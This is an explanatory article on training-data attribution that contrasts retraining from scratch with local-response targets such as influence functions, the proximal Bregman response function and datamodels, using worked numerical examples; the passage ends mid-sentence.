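# Retraining from Scratch or the Local Response of a Trained Model: Two Targets for Training-Data Attribution

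## What it means to ask how one training example affected a model

Training-data attribution studies how the examples in a training set affect a model's behavior. Developers use it to look for mislabelled examples, detect data planted by an attacker, and estimate how a model would change if they had to delete some of its training records. Saying that an example mattered means comparing the model with another in which the example is absent or has less weight. An attribution method's target is the counterfactual quantity it should estimate. Several targets are in use, and their values can differ greatly for neural networks.

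A training set contains N examples. Each example, written z, might be an image with its label or a passage of text. The model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ does on z, and the training objective J(θ) is the average loss over the N examples. A training algorithm starts from initial weights, usually random ones, and adjusts them step by step to reduce J. Most algorithms use the gradient, written ∇, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases; a step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. It is recorded in the Hessian, H, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight. Near a minimum, a small move in a direction of high curvature raises the loss a lot, while even a large move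 in a flat direction raises it only a little. A measurement is the number whose change an analyst wants to explain, such as the model's loss on one test example.

We can ask two questions about how a training example z affected a model. The first is how the model would differ if z had never been in the training set. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) framed attribution this way, and *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) still treats this as perhaps the most natural notion of an example's relevance. Leave-one-out retraining answers the question directly by training again on the other N − 1 examples and comparing the two models. The second question is how the trained model's weights would move if z counted for slightly less. Most practical methods compute a local response of this kind because leave-one-out retraining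 needs a whole training run for every example under study.

### Weakening an example by degrees

A single formula connects the two questions. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, write the objective with z downweighted as

J(θ) − εL(z, θ)

where ε is the amount of weight taken away from z. At ε = 0 this is the ordinary training objective. At ε = 1/N the subtraction cancels z's share of the average exactly, and what remains is the loss on the other examples, up to a constant factor that does not move the minimum. The response function θ(ε) gives the weights that minimise the downweighted objective for each ε. Removing the example means going all the way along this curve to ε = 1/N. The local question concerns the direction and speed with which the curve leaves its starting point.

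The influence function is the first-order expansion of the response function around ε = 0, that is, a straight line in place of the curve. Its derivation takes three steps. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(θ(ε)) − ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0 for every ε. Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε = 0, gives H θ′(0) − ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, where θ̂ denotes the trained weights and θ′(0) the slope of the response function. Solving for the slope yields

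θ(ε) ≈ θ̂ + ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on z at the trained weights, H is the Hessian of J at the same point, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The gradient supplies the direction in which the loss on z would rise fastest. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian lengthens the step in flat directions and shortens it in steep ones, where the rest of the data holds the weights in place. (Koh and Liang add weight to z rather than taking it away, so their formula has a minus sign.)

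For a measurement m, the chain rule adds one more factor:

m(θ(ε)) − m(θ̂) ≈ ε ∇m(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The superscript T turns the gradient of m into a row, so the product is a single number. Setting ε = 1/N gives the predicted effect of removing z altogether. This requires no retraining, but H is hard to work with because a model with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Practical methods avoid writing out H and compute only its products with particular vectors.

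### When the loss has a single minimum

The derivation treats θ(ε) as a single set of weights. This is valid when the objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. Such an objective has one lowest point, and any sound algorithm reaches it if run for long enough. Retraining from scratch (a cold start, from the initial weights) and warm-start retraining (continuing from the trained weights on the changed data) therefore end at the same weights. Logistic regression, a standard classification method, has a strongly convex objective when it includes a penalty on large weights.

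Estimating a mean is a simple example. Suppose the data are 1, 2 and 6, the model has one weight θ, and the loss on a data point x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ̂ = 3. If we remove the 6, the minimum moves to 1.5, and training reaches it whether it starts from 0, from 100 or from the old answer of 3.

For the influence function, the gradient of the loss on 6 at the trained weight is 3 − 6 = −3, the Hessian is 1, and ε is 1/3. The predicted weight is therefore 3 + 1/3 × 1 × (−3) = 2.0. The predicted change is in the right direction but a third smaller than the change from retraining.

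Since the problem has only one minimum and training has reached it, the whole of the error comes from replacing a curve with a line. The exact response function here is

θ(ε) = 3 − 3ε/(1 − ε) = 3 − 3(ε + ε² + ε³ + …)

and the influence function keeps only the first term in the bracket. At ε = 1/3 that term accounts for a shift of −1, and the terms left out add up to the missing −0.5. The reason is that deleting the 6 also deletes a third of the curvature. The Hessian falls from 1 to 2/3, but the influence function goes on using the old value. A Newton step, which divides by the updated curvature, gives −1 ÷ ⅔ = −1.5 and lands on the right answer. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, note that this holds for any quadratic loss. The price is a new matrix inversion for each removal, whereas the influence function can reuse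 one inverse for all of them.

The error from linearising depends on the example's leverage h, roughly the share of the curvature that the example supplies. In the mean example h is 1/3, and multiplying the influence estimate by 1/(1 − h) = 1.5 corrects it. With a thousand data points the factor would be 1.001, a negligible correction. But leverage can be large when a model has as many weights as examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested the correction on logistic regression with image, email and audio data, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training set. The plain influence function typically underestimated the effect of removal, while the rescaled version stayed close to the result of refitting.

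Estimating the change in a measurement requires a further linearisation. Suppose the measurement is the loss on a test point at 2. The loss is 0.5 before the removal and 0.125 after it, a fall of 0.375. The chain-rule formula predicts a fall of 1, which would make the loss negative. Such scores can be more useful for ranking examples than for predicting the size of a change.

### From robust statistics to machine learning

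The two questions have separate origins in statistics. Hampel (1974) studied the first derivative of an estimator to describe its local robustness, meaning how it reacts to slight contamination of the data. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far the estimate moves, relative to its statistical uncertainty, when the regression is refit without one point. Cook showed that linear regression doesn't require this refitting, because the deleted-point estimate can be computed from the full fit. In annual US employment data from 1947 to 1962, the year that fitted worst was 1956, but deleting 1951 moved the estimate most, so the point with the largest error need not be the most influential.

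Nine years later, Cook (1986) drew the distinction explicitly in *Assessment of Local Influence*, calling deletion a global measure of influence and a small change in weight a local one. In Cook's example, deleting either of two data points, A and B, moves a regression fit equally far, but slightly reducing B's weight moves the fit about twenty times as far as the same reduction for A. The difference comes from leverage, h. A first-order estimate recovers a fraction 1 − h of the effect of deleting a point, which is 5% for A and 99% for B. The local ranking of examples can therefore differ from the ranking by deletion even in linear regression, with a single minimum and no randomness.

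Koh and Liang brought the influence function into modern machine learning in 2017, with methods that made it practical to compute for larger models. For logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, its predictions closely matched leave-one-out retraining. They also tried a small convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, with 2,616 weights. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. However, they measured the actual changes by removing each example and training for 30,000 more steps from the existing weights. This warm-start retraining gives evidence about how the model responds near its trained weights, but only indirect evidence about what training from scratch would have produced. Koh and Liang described influence functions as measuring "the effect of local changes".

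### What neural networks change

A neural network usually has many minima, often because it has more weights than the data can determine. Consider a model with two weights and two training examples, where each example determines one weight and is fitted perfectly when that weight equals 1. Training on both from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). Without the second example, retraining from (0, 0) ends at (1, 0), because nothing moves the second weight. Warm-start retraining stays at (1, 1), because the loss on the remaining example is already zero. The influence function also predicts no change, because the gradient of a perfectly fitted example is zero. The second example therefore accounts for the second weight's entire value under retraining from scratch and none of it under the local response, with no approximation error in either result.

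The formula also fails when the loss has zero curvature in some direction, because the Hessian then has no inverse. Away from a minimum, the curvature may even be negative, meaning that the loss curves downward. The usual remedy starts by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights near θ̂ and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. This rules out negative curvature for squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification and language modelling. Damping then adds a positive constant λ to the diagonal of the matrix, which makes it invertible.

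Damping changes the target, although it looks like a numerical convenience. Bae and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to adding a penalty to the objective of ½λ times the squared distance from the trained weights. In the mean example, λ = 1 halves the predicted step, so the estimate goes from 3 to 2.5 instead of 2, while retraining still gives 1.5.

Developers also commonly stop training early, to save computation or to keep the model from fitting noise. The gradient of J is then not zero, so the first step of the derivation fails. Suppose that training on 1, 2 and 6 started at 0 and stopped at θ = 1. Continuing without the 6 would raise the weight to 1.5, but only because training was unfinished; continuing with the 6 would raise it to 3. Bae and colleagues regard such extra training as a nuisance when the aim is to isolate one example. Their proximal Bregman response function (PBRF)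 is a substitute target that treats the stopped weights as optimal.

Training is also random, because the initial weights and the order of the examples usually depend on a random seed. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) observe in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that the seed alone can significantly affect an example's influence. A neural network trained twice on the same data generally ends with different weights, so the difference between one run with z and one run without it reflects both z and chance. This would not happen if the loss had a single minimum, because every completed run would end there.

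## Retraining from scratch as the target, and the problem of random training

Retraining from scratch treats the whole of training as a function. Its input is a dataset S, and its output f(S) is a measurement of the model that a fixed training procedure produces from S. If D is the full training set and D∖z is the same set without example z, the effect of removing z is

f(D∖z) − f(D)

The definition does not involve gradients or curvature, so it also applies when training stops early or the loss has many minima, cases where the derivation of the influence function is not valid.

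Using retraining from scratch as the target requires a complete description of the training procedure. For example, if training makes a fixed number of passes over the data, removing a tenth of the data also removes a tenth of the updates, and the shorter run may itself change the model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues kept the number of updates constant for this reason in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025). When a system gathers its own data as it learns, removing an early example can also change what the system collects later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) counts that change as part of the target.

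Many researchers treat the result of retraining as the ground truth for attribution. Removing an example is an intervention, so retraining without it measures its causal effect on the model and not just its resemblance to test examples. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) argue in *TRAK* that an attribution method is useful to the extent that it predicts how the model would behave if trained on a different subset of the data. Anyone with enough computing power can check such a prediction by retraining. Retraining also captures everything that happens between the initial and final weights, including effects that the local response misses, as in the two-weight model described earlier.

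The obvious drawback of retraining from scratch is the amount of computation it takes. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call checking attributions directly by retraining computationally prohibitive for large models. They instead fine-tuned language models on invented facts, so that the documents stating a fact were its only possible source. This establishes which documents taught the model the fact, but not how much the model would change without any one of them.

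### The same data, different models

Training a neural network depends on the random seed, so f(S) is not a single number. We can write it as f(S, ξ), where ξ stands for everything the seed determines. The usual remedy is to average f(S, ξ) over seeds. If F(S) is this average, the target becomes F(D∖z) − F(D), which describes a training procedure and the range of models it can produce. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) accordingly describes its work as a study of model classes, not specific models.

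Suppose the loss on a test example averages 0.500 over seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.050, and removing z raises the average to 0.505 without changing the spread. The effect of z is then a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. If we train one model with z and another without it, using independent seeds, the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of about 0.071. If the losses are normally distributed, this difference has the right sign only 53% of the time.

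In an early study, *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) found that noise on this scale was common. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits and on 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled images. For every training example, they compared models trained with and without it, using ten runs of each kind and the last five saved versions of the weights from each run. They then tested whether the average effect on each test image differed from zero. Such a test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the removal had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. When the initial weights varied, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. When only the composition of the batches varied, the averages fell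 to 0.025 and 0.487, so the initial weights were the larger source of noise.

The problem is, if anything, worse than these figures suggest. The test counted every pairing of a model trained with the example and a model trained without it as a separate observation. Many of these pairings share a model, so counting them separately makes an effect look more certain than it is. Nguyen and colleagues found that few pairs of training and test examples had a stable effect, and they advised practitioners to trust attribution only for pairs that do.

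### Reducible and irreducible error

Seed noise limits how well any attribution method can predict the outcome of a retraining run. Let f̂(S) be a method's prediction for a model trained on S. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(f̂(S) − f(S, ξ))²] = (f̂(S) − F(S))² + E[(f(S, ξ) − F(S))²]

The first part is the reducible error, which is zero if the method predicts the average outcome exactly. The second is the irreducible error, which is the variance between seeds. There is no cross term because deviations from an average cancel out when averaged. A method given only the list of examples in S cannot lower the irreducible error.

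In the example above, the irreducible error is 0.050² = 0.0025. A method that ignored the removal and predicted 0.500 instead of 0.505 would add 0.005² = 0.000025, or 1% of that. If we judged predictions by individual runs, we could therefore barely distinguish a perfect prediction of the average effect from a prediction of no effect.

Fixing the random seed removes the irreducible error. Ilyas and Engstrom do this, but it changes the target to what one particular training run would have produced with different data.

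### Datamodels and the linear datamodelling score

Researchers can also strengthen the signal by removing many examples at once. Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For every test image they recorded the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. They then fitted a linear formula, called a datamodel, to predict the margin from the list of training images that each classifier had seen:

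predicted margin = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over the training images i in the subset

Each coefficient θᵢ estimates how much including image i in the training set adds to the margin on average. These coefficients are not the classifier's weights. The fitting procedure penalised nonzero coefficients, because most training images should matter little for any one test image.

Datamodels also worked for deliberately chosen removals. Ilyas and colleagues removed sets of 10 to 1,280 images, retrained, and found a rank correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and actual changes. For about a fifth of 300 test images, they estimated that removing fewer than 40 well-chosen training images would make the average model misclassify the test image. Retraining from scratch can therefore reveal large, predictable effects of small groups of examples, even when noise hides the effects of most single examples.

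Fitting datamodels is too expensive for most purposes, and Park and colleagues treat them as an "oracle" against which to compare cheaper methods. They use the same kind of retraining to define the linear datamodelling score, which has since become a standard test of attribution methods. The score for one measurement takes five steps:

1. Use the method under test to give every training example a score for its effect on the measurement.
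2. Draw a number of random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
3. Add up the scores of the examples in each subset. The sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Train new models from scratch on each subset, usually with several seeds, and average the measurement over them.
5. Rank the subsets by prediction and again by measured average, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

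The final figure is the average over many test examples. Suppose, for example, that a method gives four training examples the scores A = 0.4, B = 0.1, C = −0.2 and D = 0.3, and that we retrain on four subsets, each containing two of these examples.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Average measurement after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| B, D | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| A, C | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| C, D | 0.1 | 1.2 |

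The method puts the two middle subsets in the wrong order, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Only the order matters, so the method would get the same score if its predictions were all ten times too small.

Removing many examples at once makes the differences between datasets larger relative to the seed noise. Suppose each of 10,000 training examples changes a loss by 0.005, some up and some down at random, and these effects add. Across random halves of the data, the average loss would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.25. That is five times the seed spread of 0.050 in the earlier example, whereas removing a single example changes the loss by only a tenth of that spread. Each retraining run also gives information about thousands of examples, rather than just one as in a leave-one-out run.

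Even so, the noise can remain large. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how it pulls the score towards zero. Let λ be the variance between seeds divided by the variance of the average outcome across subsets, and let R be the number of training runs per subset. For the ordinary (Pearson) correlation,

observed correlation = true correlation ÷ √(1 + λ/R)

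and the rank correlation shrinks in a similar way. The median λ was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering dataset. With λ = 3.43, a method that predicted every average perfectly would score about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. A low score can therefore reflect the noise in the test as well as faults in the method. Vary and colleagues correct for this by using the disagreement between runs on the same subset to estimate the seed variance, and then subtracting it. By the same means, they could reproduce the conventional five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs.

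The score has other limits that extra runs do not remove. Like the influence function, it assumes that the effects of examples add up. But if a training set contains two copies of the same image, removing either copy may change little while removing both changes a lot. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the joint effect of related examples can be much larger than the sum of their individual effects. The size of the subsets also matters. Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted on different fractions of the data were better at predicting different kinds of removal. A high score on random halves is good evidence about large changes to the dataset, but weaker evidence about leave-one-out retraining.

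### Effects beyond the average

The linear datamodelling score compares averages, but removing an example can also change how much the models vary. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues therefore make the whole distribution of outcomes the target, an approach they call distributional training data attribution. Let X be the measurement for a model trained on D, and Y the measurement for a model trained on D∖z, each with a random seed. The influence of z is some measure of the difference between the distributions of X and Y. They give three examples:

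- Mean influence is E(X) − E(Y), the difference between the averages.
- Variance influence is Var(Y) − Var(X), the increase in variance when z is absent.
- Wasserstein influence is the least distance, as a root mean square, by which we would have to move the outcomes in one distribution to turn it into the other.

For two normal distributions, the Wasserstein distance is √((difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²). Suppose a measurement has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2. Removing example A raises the mean to 1.3 and doesn't change the standard deviation, while removing B raises the mean to only 1.1 but increases the standard deviation to 0.7. A has the larger mean influence (0.3 against 0.1 in absolute size), but B has the larger variance influence and the larger Wasserstein influence (about 0.51 against 0.3). The Wasserstein distance has no sign, so it doesn't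 show whether an example raised or lowered the measurement.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in a small regression task, where they trained networks to fit a curve to data with one input variable. The most influential training point was x₃₀ by mean influence but x₃₁ by Wasserstein influence. Removing x₃₁ changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between training runs. The point's main effect was therefore to make training more repeatable, which averages alone would not show. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, they predicted which training examples affected the variance of a measurement while hardly affecting its mean, and retraining confirmed the predictions.

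They also compared the three measures on groups of examples, using 20 training sets that each lacked a random 10% of the data. The rankings by mean and Wasserstein influence were fairly close. On a concrete-strength dataset, the total displacement between these two rankings was 27 places out of a possible 200. It was 130 between the mean and variance rankings, close to the average of about 133 for two unrelated rankings of 20 items. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because a variance estimated from 50 runs, as here, is typically off by about 20%. Still, the measures define different targets, and a method that is accurate for one may be poor for another.

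### Is leave-one-out retraining broken or just noisy?

Several researchers had reported that influence functions fail to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining in neural networks, and some concluded that the methods cannot estimate this target. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". They argue that we should expect a low correlation when the signal is small and the noise is large, even if a method correctly predicts the change in distribution.

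They tested this with a small network trained on the concrete data. For each of several examples, they predicted the effect of removal with unrolled differentiation, which calculates how a small change in an example's weight would carry through every step of training. They then retrained without the example. The correlation between predictions and individual runs was close to 0, but when they compared averages over seeds, it rose with the number of seeds and approached 90% with hundreds. The original and retrained models used independent seeds, so the agreement did not depend on matching one run to another.

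This is good evidence that the target contains a signal and that at least one method can recover it. It is weaker evidence about large models, because the network was small and unrolled differentiation, unlike ordinary influence functions, follows the whole training run. It also suggests caution about earlier negative results. For example, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between the average estimates of the methods they tested and the average effects of retraining, but they had only ten runs of each kind.

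The number of runs needed grows quickly as the effect shrinks. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the change in the average, then the difference between two averages, each over R independent runs, has a standard error of σ√(2/R). For δ to be twice this error, R must be 8(σ/δ)². In the example with σ = 0.050 and δ = 0.005, R is 800, which means 800 runs with z and 800 without it.

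Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. If two runs share a seed and their outcomes have a correlation of r, the requirement falls to 8(1 − r)(σ/δ)² pairs, which is 80 pairs when r = 0.9. Pairing doesn't change the average effect. *LoRIF* (2026) used paired runs to test attribution for GPT2-small, a small language model. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked a different example. Models with the same seed had the same initial weights and the same division of the data into batches. Measuring the effects of 50 examples still took 2,550 training runs.

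### Influence as a hypothesis test

Two training examples can also have the same average effect but call for different decisions. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives the case of two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise has no effect, so the average gain is the same. A developer who will retrain once should probably remove the first, because removing the second is unlikely to make any difference. A developer who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

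They define an example's influence by how easily someone could tell from a model's behaviour whether the example was in its training data. The null hypothesis is that the model was trained on the full dataset, and the alternative is that the example was left out. Someone using a test can wrongly conclude that the example was absent, or wrongly conclude that it was present. The trade-off curve gives the lowest achievable rate of the second error for each rate of the first. If even the best test does little better than guessing, the example has little influence. Privacy researchers use much the same test to check whether a model reveals that a particular person's record was in its training data.

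Two trade-off curves may cross, in which case neither example is more influential in every respect. Panda and colleagues argue that this matters less in practice because training consists of many small updates, whose combined curve approaches a standard form. This form is the curve for telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means that differ by μ. The single number μ, which can be positive or negative, then serves as the example's influence. They estimate μ from gradients collected during a single training run, and used the method to find poisoned examples in fine-tuning data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Because μ describes a shift between distributions of equal width, it would be a poor summary of a point like x₃₁, whose removal mainly widened the distribution.

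For the example whose removal raises the average loss from 0.500 to 0.505, μ is 0.1 if the losses are normally distributed. If z had even odds of being in a model's training data, the best possible guess from that model's loss about whether z was included would be right about 52% of the time. The target is still well defined, and it can be estimated with enough retraining. It could also help a developer choose data for many future models, because small effects can accumulate. If the effects add, removing 20 examples like z would raise the average loss by 0.1, or two standard deviations. The target is much less informative for a developer who wants to understand one finished model. That model's loss might be 0.45 or 0.55 because of its seed alone, and z may have had a larger effect in that run than it has on average, or an opposite one.

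## Local response: the exact definitions

A developer who wants to understand one trained model can start from its weights and ask how they would change if we removed a training example z and re-optimised nearby. Every comparison then starts from the same weights, so random initialisation no longer adds noise. Re-optimising "nearby" can mean taking a single gradient step, continuing training without z (warm-start retraining), minimising the objective that defines the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), or training further both with and without z and taking the difference. For the same model and example, these four targets can give effects of different sizes and even opposite signs.

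### A model with two training examples

A model small enough to solve by hand makes the differences visible. It has two weights, and its prediction for inputs (x₁, x₂) is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. There are two training examples:

- A has inputs (1, 0) and label 1.
- B has inputs (1, 1) and label 2.

The loss is ½(prediction − label)². Averaged over N = 2 examples, the training objective is

J(θ) = ¼(θ₁ − 1)² + ¼(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)²

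We remove B and measure the change in the prediction at B's own inputs, which is θ₁ + θ₂. Removing B takes away the second square and leaves ¼(θ₁ − 1)². (A's loss keeps its weight of ½ here. Rescaling it to 1 would not move the minimum, but it would make each gradient step longer.)

If training starts at (0, 0) and runs to convergence, the weights end up where they did in the earlier two-weight model. Training on both examples gives (1, 1), retraining from scratch without B gives (1, 0), and warm-start retraining without B leaves the weights at (1, 1). Removing B therefore lowers the prediction from 2 to 1 when the model is retrained from scratch, but doesn't change it when retraining starts from the trained weights.

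The full objective has only one minimum, so the original training run would have reached (1, 1) from any starting point. The disagreement arises because removing B leaves a line of minima, with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ free. Bae and colleagues note that gradient descent on a quadratic objective ends at the minimum closest to its starting point.

At convergence the model fits B perfectly, so all the local targets give zero. They come apart when training stops early. Suppose it stops after one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.6, the learning rate being the number that multiplies the gradient. The gradient of J at (0, 0) is (−1.5, −1), so the trained weights are

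θ̂ = (0.9, 0.6)

The prediction for A is 0.9, which is 0.1 too low. The prediction for B is 1.5, which is 0.5 too low, so the gradient of B's loss is (−0.5, −0.5).

Retraining from scratch without B, on the same one-step schedule, starts with a gradient of (−0.5, 0) and ends at (0.3, 0). The prediction drops from 1.5 to 0.3, a change of −1.2. With A's loss rescaled, the change would be −0.9.

### One gradient step

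The simplest local target compares two single steps from θ̂, one on all the data and one on the data without z. Since z contributes 1/N of the gradient of J, the weights after the two steps differ by

(η/N) ∇L(z, θ̂)

where η is the learning rate. The gradients of all the other examples cancel. For a measurement m, the first-order effect is

(η/N) ∇m(θ̂)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ̂)

In the example, the gradient of the measurement is (1, 1), and its dot product with (−0.5, −0.5) is −1. The effect of removing B is then −0.5η, or −0.3 at the original learning rate of η = 0.6.

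This target requires only two gradients, and the learning rate doesn't affect the ranking of examples because it scales every score equally. Its weakness is that it ignores curvature. The other training examples affect the score only through the weights at which we take the gradients, so the score doesn't reflect whether those examples would keep the prediction from changing.

### Warm-start retraining

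Warm-start retraining minimises the objective without z, J(θ) − (1/N)L(z, θ), starting from θ̂. In the example, θ₁ moves from 0.9 to 1 and θ₂ stays at 0.6. The prediction rises from 1.5 to 1.6, so the effect of removing B appears to be +0.1.

That sign is misleading, because B's label is 2 and B was pulling the prediction up. The movement comes from unfinished training, as in the earlier example of a mean whose training stopped too soon. Here, A still had an error of 0.1.

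Damping does not remove this effect. If we add a penalty of ½ times the squared distance from θ̂, the best θ₁ is about 0.933 and the change shrinks to +0.03, which is still in the wrong direction.

### Building the PBRF

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, trace the trouble with influence functions in neural networks to the two problems described earlier, non-unique minima and unfinished training. The PBRF deals with both by changing the objective. It gives the weights θ that minimise

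(1/N) Σᵢ Breg(yᵢ(θ), yᵢ(θ̂)) − ε L(z, θ) + ½λ‖θ − θ̂‖²

Here yᵢ(θ) is the model's output on training example i. As before, λ is the damping strength, and ε = 1/N removes z completely. (Grosse and colleagues add weight to z, so the middle term has a plus sign in their version.)

**The Bregman term** deals with unfinished training. For an example with label t, the Bregman divergence between new outputs y and the trained model's outputs ŷ is

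Breg(y, ŷ) = L(y, t) − L(ŷ, t) − ∇L(ŷ, t)ᵀ(y − ŷ)

where the gradient is with respect to the outputs. If we draw the tangent to the loss curve at ŷ, the divergence is the height of the curve above that tangent at y. Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex in the model's outputs, so the curve never dips below its tangent. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero when the outputs haven't changed.

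For squared error, the formula reduces to ½(y − ŷ)², which does not depend on the label. Bae and colleagues explain the term as training on the model's own predictions instead of the labels. Suppose a classifier gives the label "cat" a probability of 70%. The ordinary loss would keep falling as the probability approached 100%, but the Bregman term is lowest at 70%, so the trained model is already optimal and has no training left to do.

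**The negative loss**, −εL(z, θ), represents the removal of z, since minimising it makes the model fit z worse. At θ̂, only this term has a nonzero gradient, so it starts any movement away from θ̂. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the Bregman and proximity terms are never negative and are zero at the trained weights, so those weights are a minimum when ε = 0, no matter how early training stopped.

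**The proximity penalty**, ½λ‖θ − θ̂‖², is needed because the data may not determine all the weights. Many settings of the weights can give the same predictions, and the penalty favours the one closest to θ̂. Without the penalty, a minimum may not exist.

To see why, we can work out the PBRF for the example. Let u and v be the changes in θ₁ and θ₂. At ε = ½, the parts of the objective are:

- Bregman term: ¼u² + ¼(u + v)²
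- negative loss on B: −¼(u + v − 0.5)²
- proximity penalty: ½λ(u² + v²)

The two (u + v)² terms cancel, and the objective becomes

¼u² + ¼(u + v) + ½λ(u² + v²) − 1/16

Setting its derivatives to zero gives two equations:

(½ + λ)u + ¼ = 0
λv + ¼ = 0

With λ = 1, u is −1/6 and v is −1/4. The prediction falls by 5/12, or about 0.42, from 1.5 to 1.08. Without damping, the second equation becomes ¼ = 0, which has no solution. We can lower the objective as far as we like by making θ₂ more negative, so the PBRF has no finite value.

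This also happens with losses other than squared error. At ε = 1/N, the Bregman term for z contains L(z, θ)/N, which the negative loss cancels exactly. The remaining term is linear in the model's output on z and decreases as the output moves in the direction that worsens the fit. Only the predictions on other examples and the proximity penalty can stop this movement. If the weights can change the output on z without limit while leaving the other predictions unchanged, only the penalty can stop it. This may well be the case for a network with more weights than training examples.

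Bae and colleagues computed the PBRF by running an ordinary optimiser on this objective from θ̂, for half as many passes through the data as the original training. This takes a training run for each example removed, so the PBRF serves mainly as a standard for checking estimates that need less computation. For example, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, compared estimates of the effect of removing groups of examples with a numerically computed PBRF rather than with the minimum of the reweighted training objective.

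### Influence functions as a linearised PBRF

The damped influence function is the first-order approximation to the PBRF. We can derive it by simplifying the objective in three ways:

1. Replace the model's outputs with a linear function of the weights near θ̂.
2. Replace the loss inside the Bregman term with a quadratic curve that matches it at the trained outputs.
3. Replace the loss on z with its tangent at θ̂.

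Write Δ for θ − θ̂. After the first two changes, the Bregman term becomes ½ΔᵀGΔ, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix:

G = (1/N) Σᵢ JᵢᵀHᵢJᵢ

Jᵢ records how fast the outputs on example i change with each weight, and Hᵢ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The simplified objective is

½ΔᵀGΔ − ε∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀΔ + ½λ‖Δ‖²

Setting its gradient to zero gives (G + λI)Δ = ε∇L(z, θ̂), where I is the identity matrix. Solving for the new weights yields

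θ ≈ θ̂ + ε(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

This is the influence function with the two usual modifications, Gauss-Newton curvature and damping. Both are exactly right for the PBRF, though they looked like departures from the original derivation, which used the Hessian of the training loss. A network's loss curves as the weights change, both because the loss is a curved function of the outputs and because the outputs are a curved function of the weights. The second contribution is multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. For the Bregman term, that slope is zero at θ̂, so only the first contribution, the Gauss-Newton part, remains.

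In the example, G has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). It is the same as the Hessian, because the predictions are linear in the weights. With no damping,

Δ = ½ G⁻¹(−0.5, −0.5) = ½ (0, −1) = (0, −0.5)

so the estimated change in the prediction is −0.5. With λ = 1, Δ is about (−0.09, −0.14) and the estimate is −0.23.

With λ = 1, the estimate is little more than half the PBRF's −0.42, and with no damping it is −0.5, although the target has no finite value. The third simplification causes both discrepancies, since the first two change nothing in a linear model with squared error. A tangent has no curvature, so it cannot cancel B's share of the curvature in the Bregman term. The influence function is therefore calculated as if changes to B's prediction were still penalized. Choi and colleagues identify the same omission for groups of examples and add the missing curvature back to improve their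 estimates.

For a single example in a linear model with squared error, the leverage correction from the first section fixes the estimate. Leverage, h, is now the example's share of the damped curvature. For B with λ = 1, h is 5/11, and multiplying the estimate of −0.227 by 1/(1 − h) = 11/6 gives the PBRF's −0.417. With no damping, h is 1 because B is the only example that constrains θ₂, so the correction is infinite.

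We can also follow the undamped PBRF as B loses its weight gradually. For any ε below ½, the change in the prediction is

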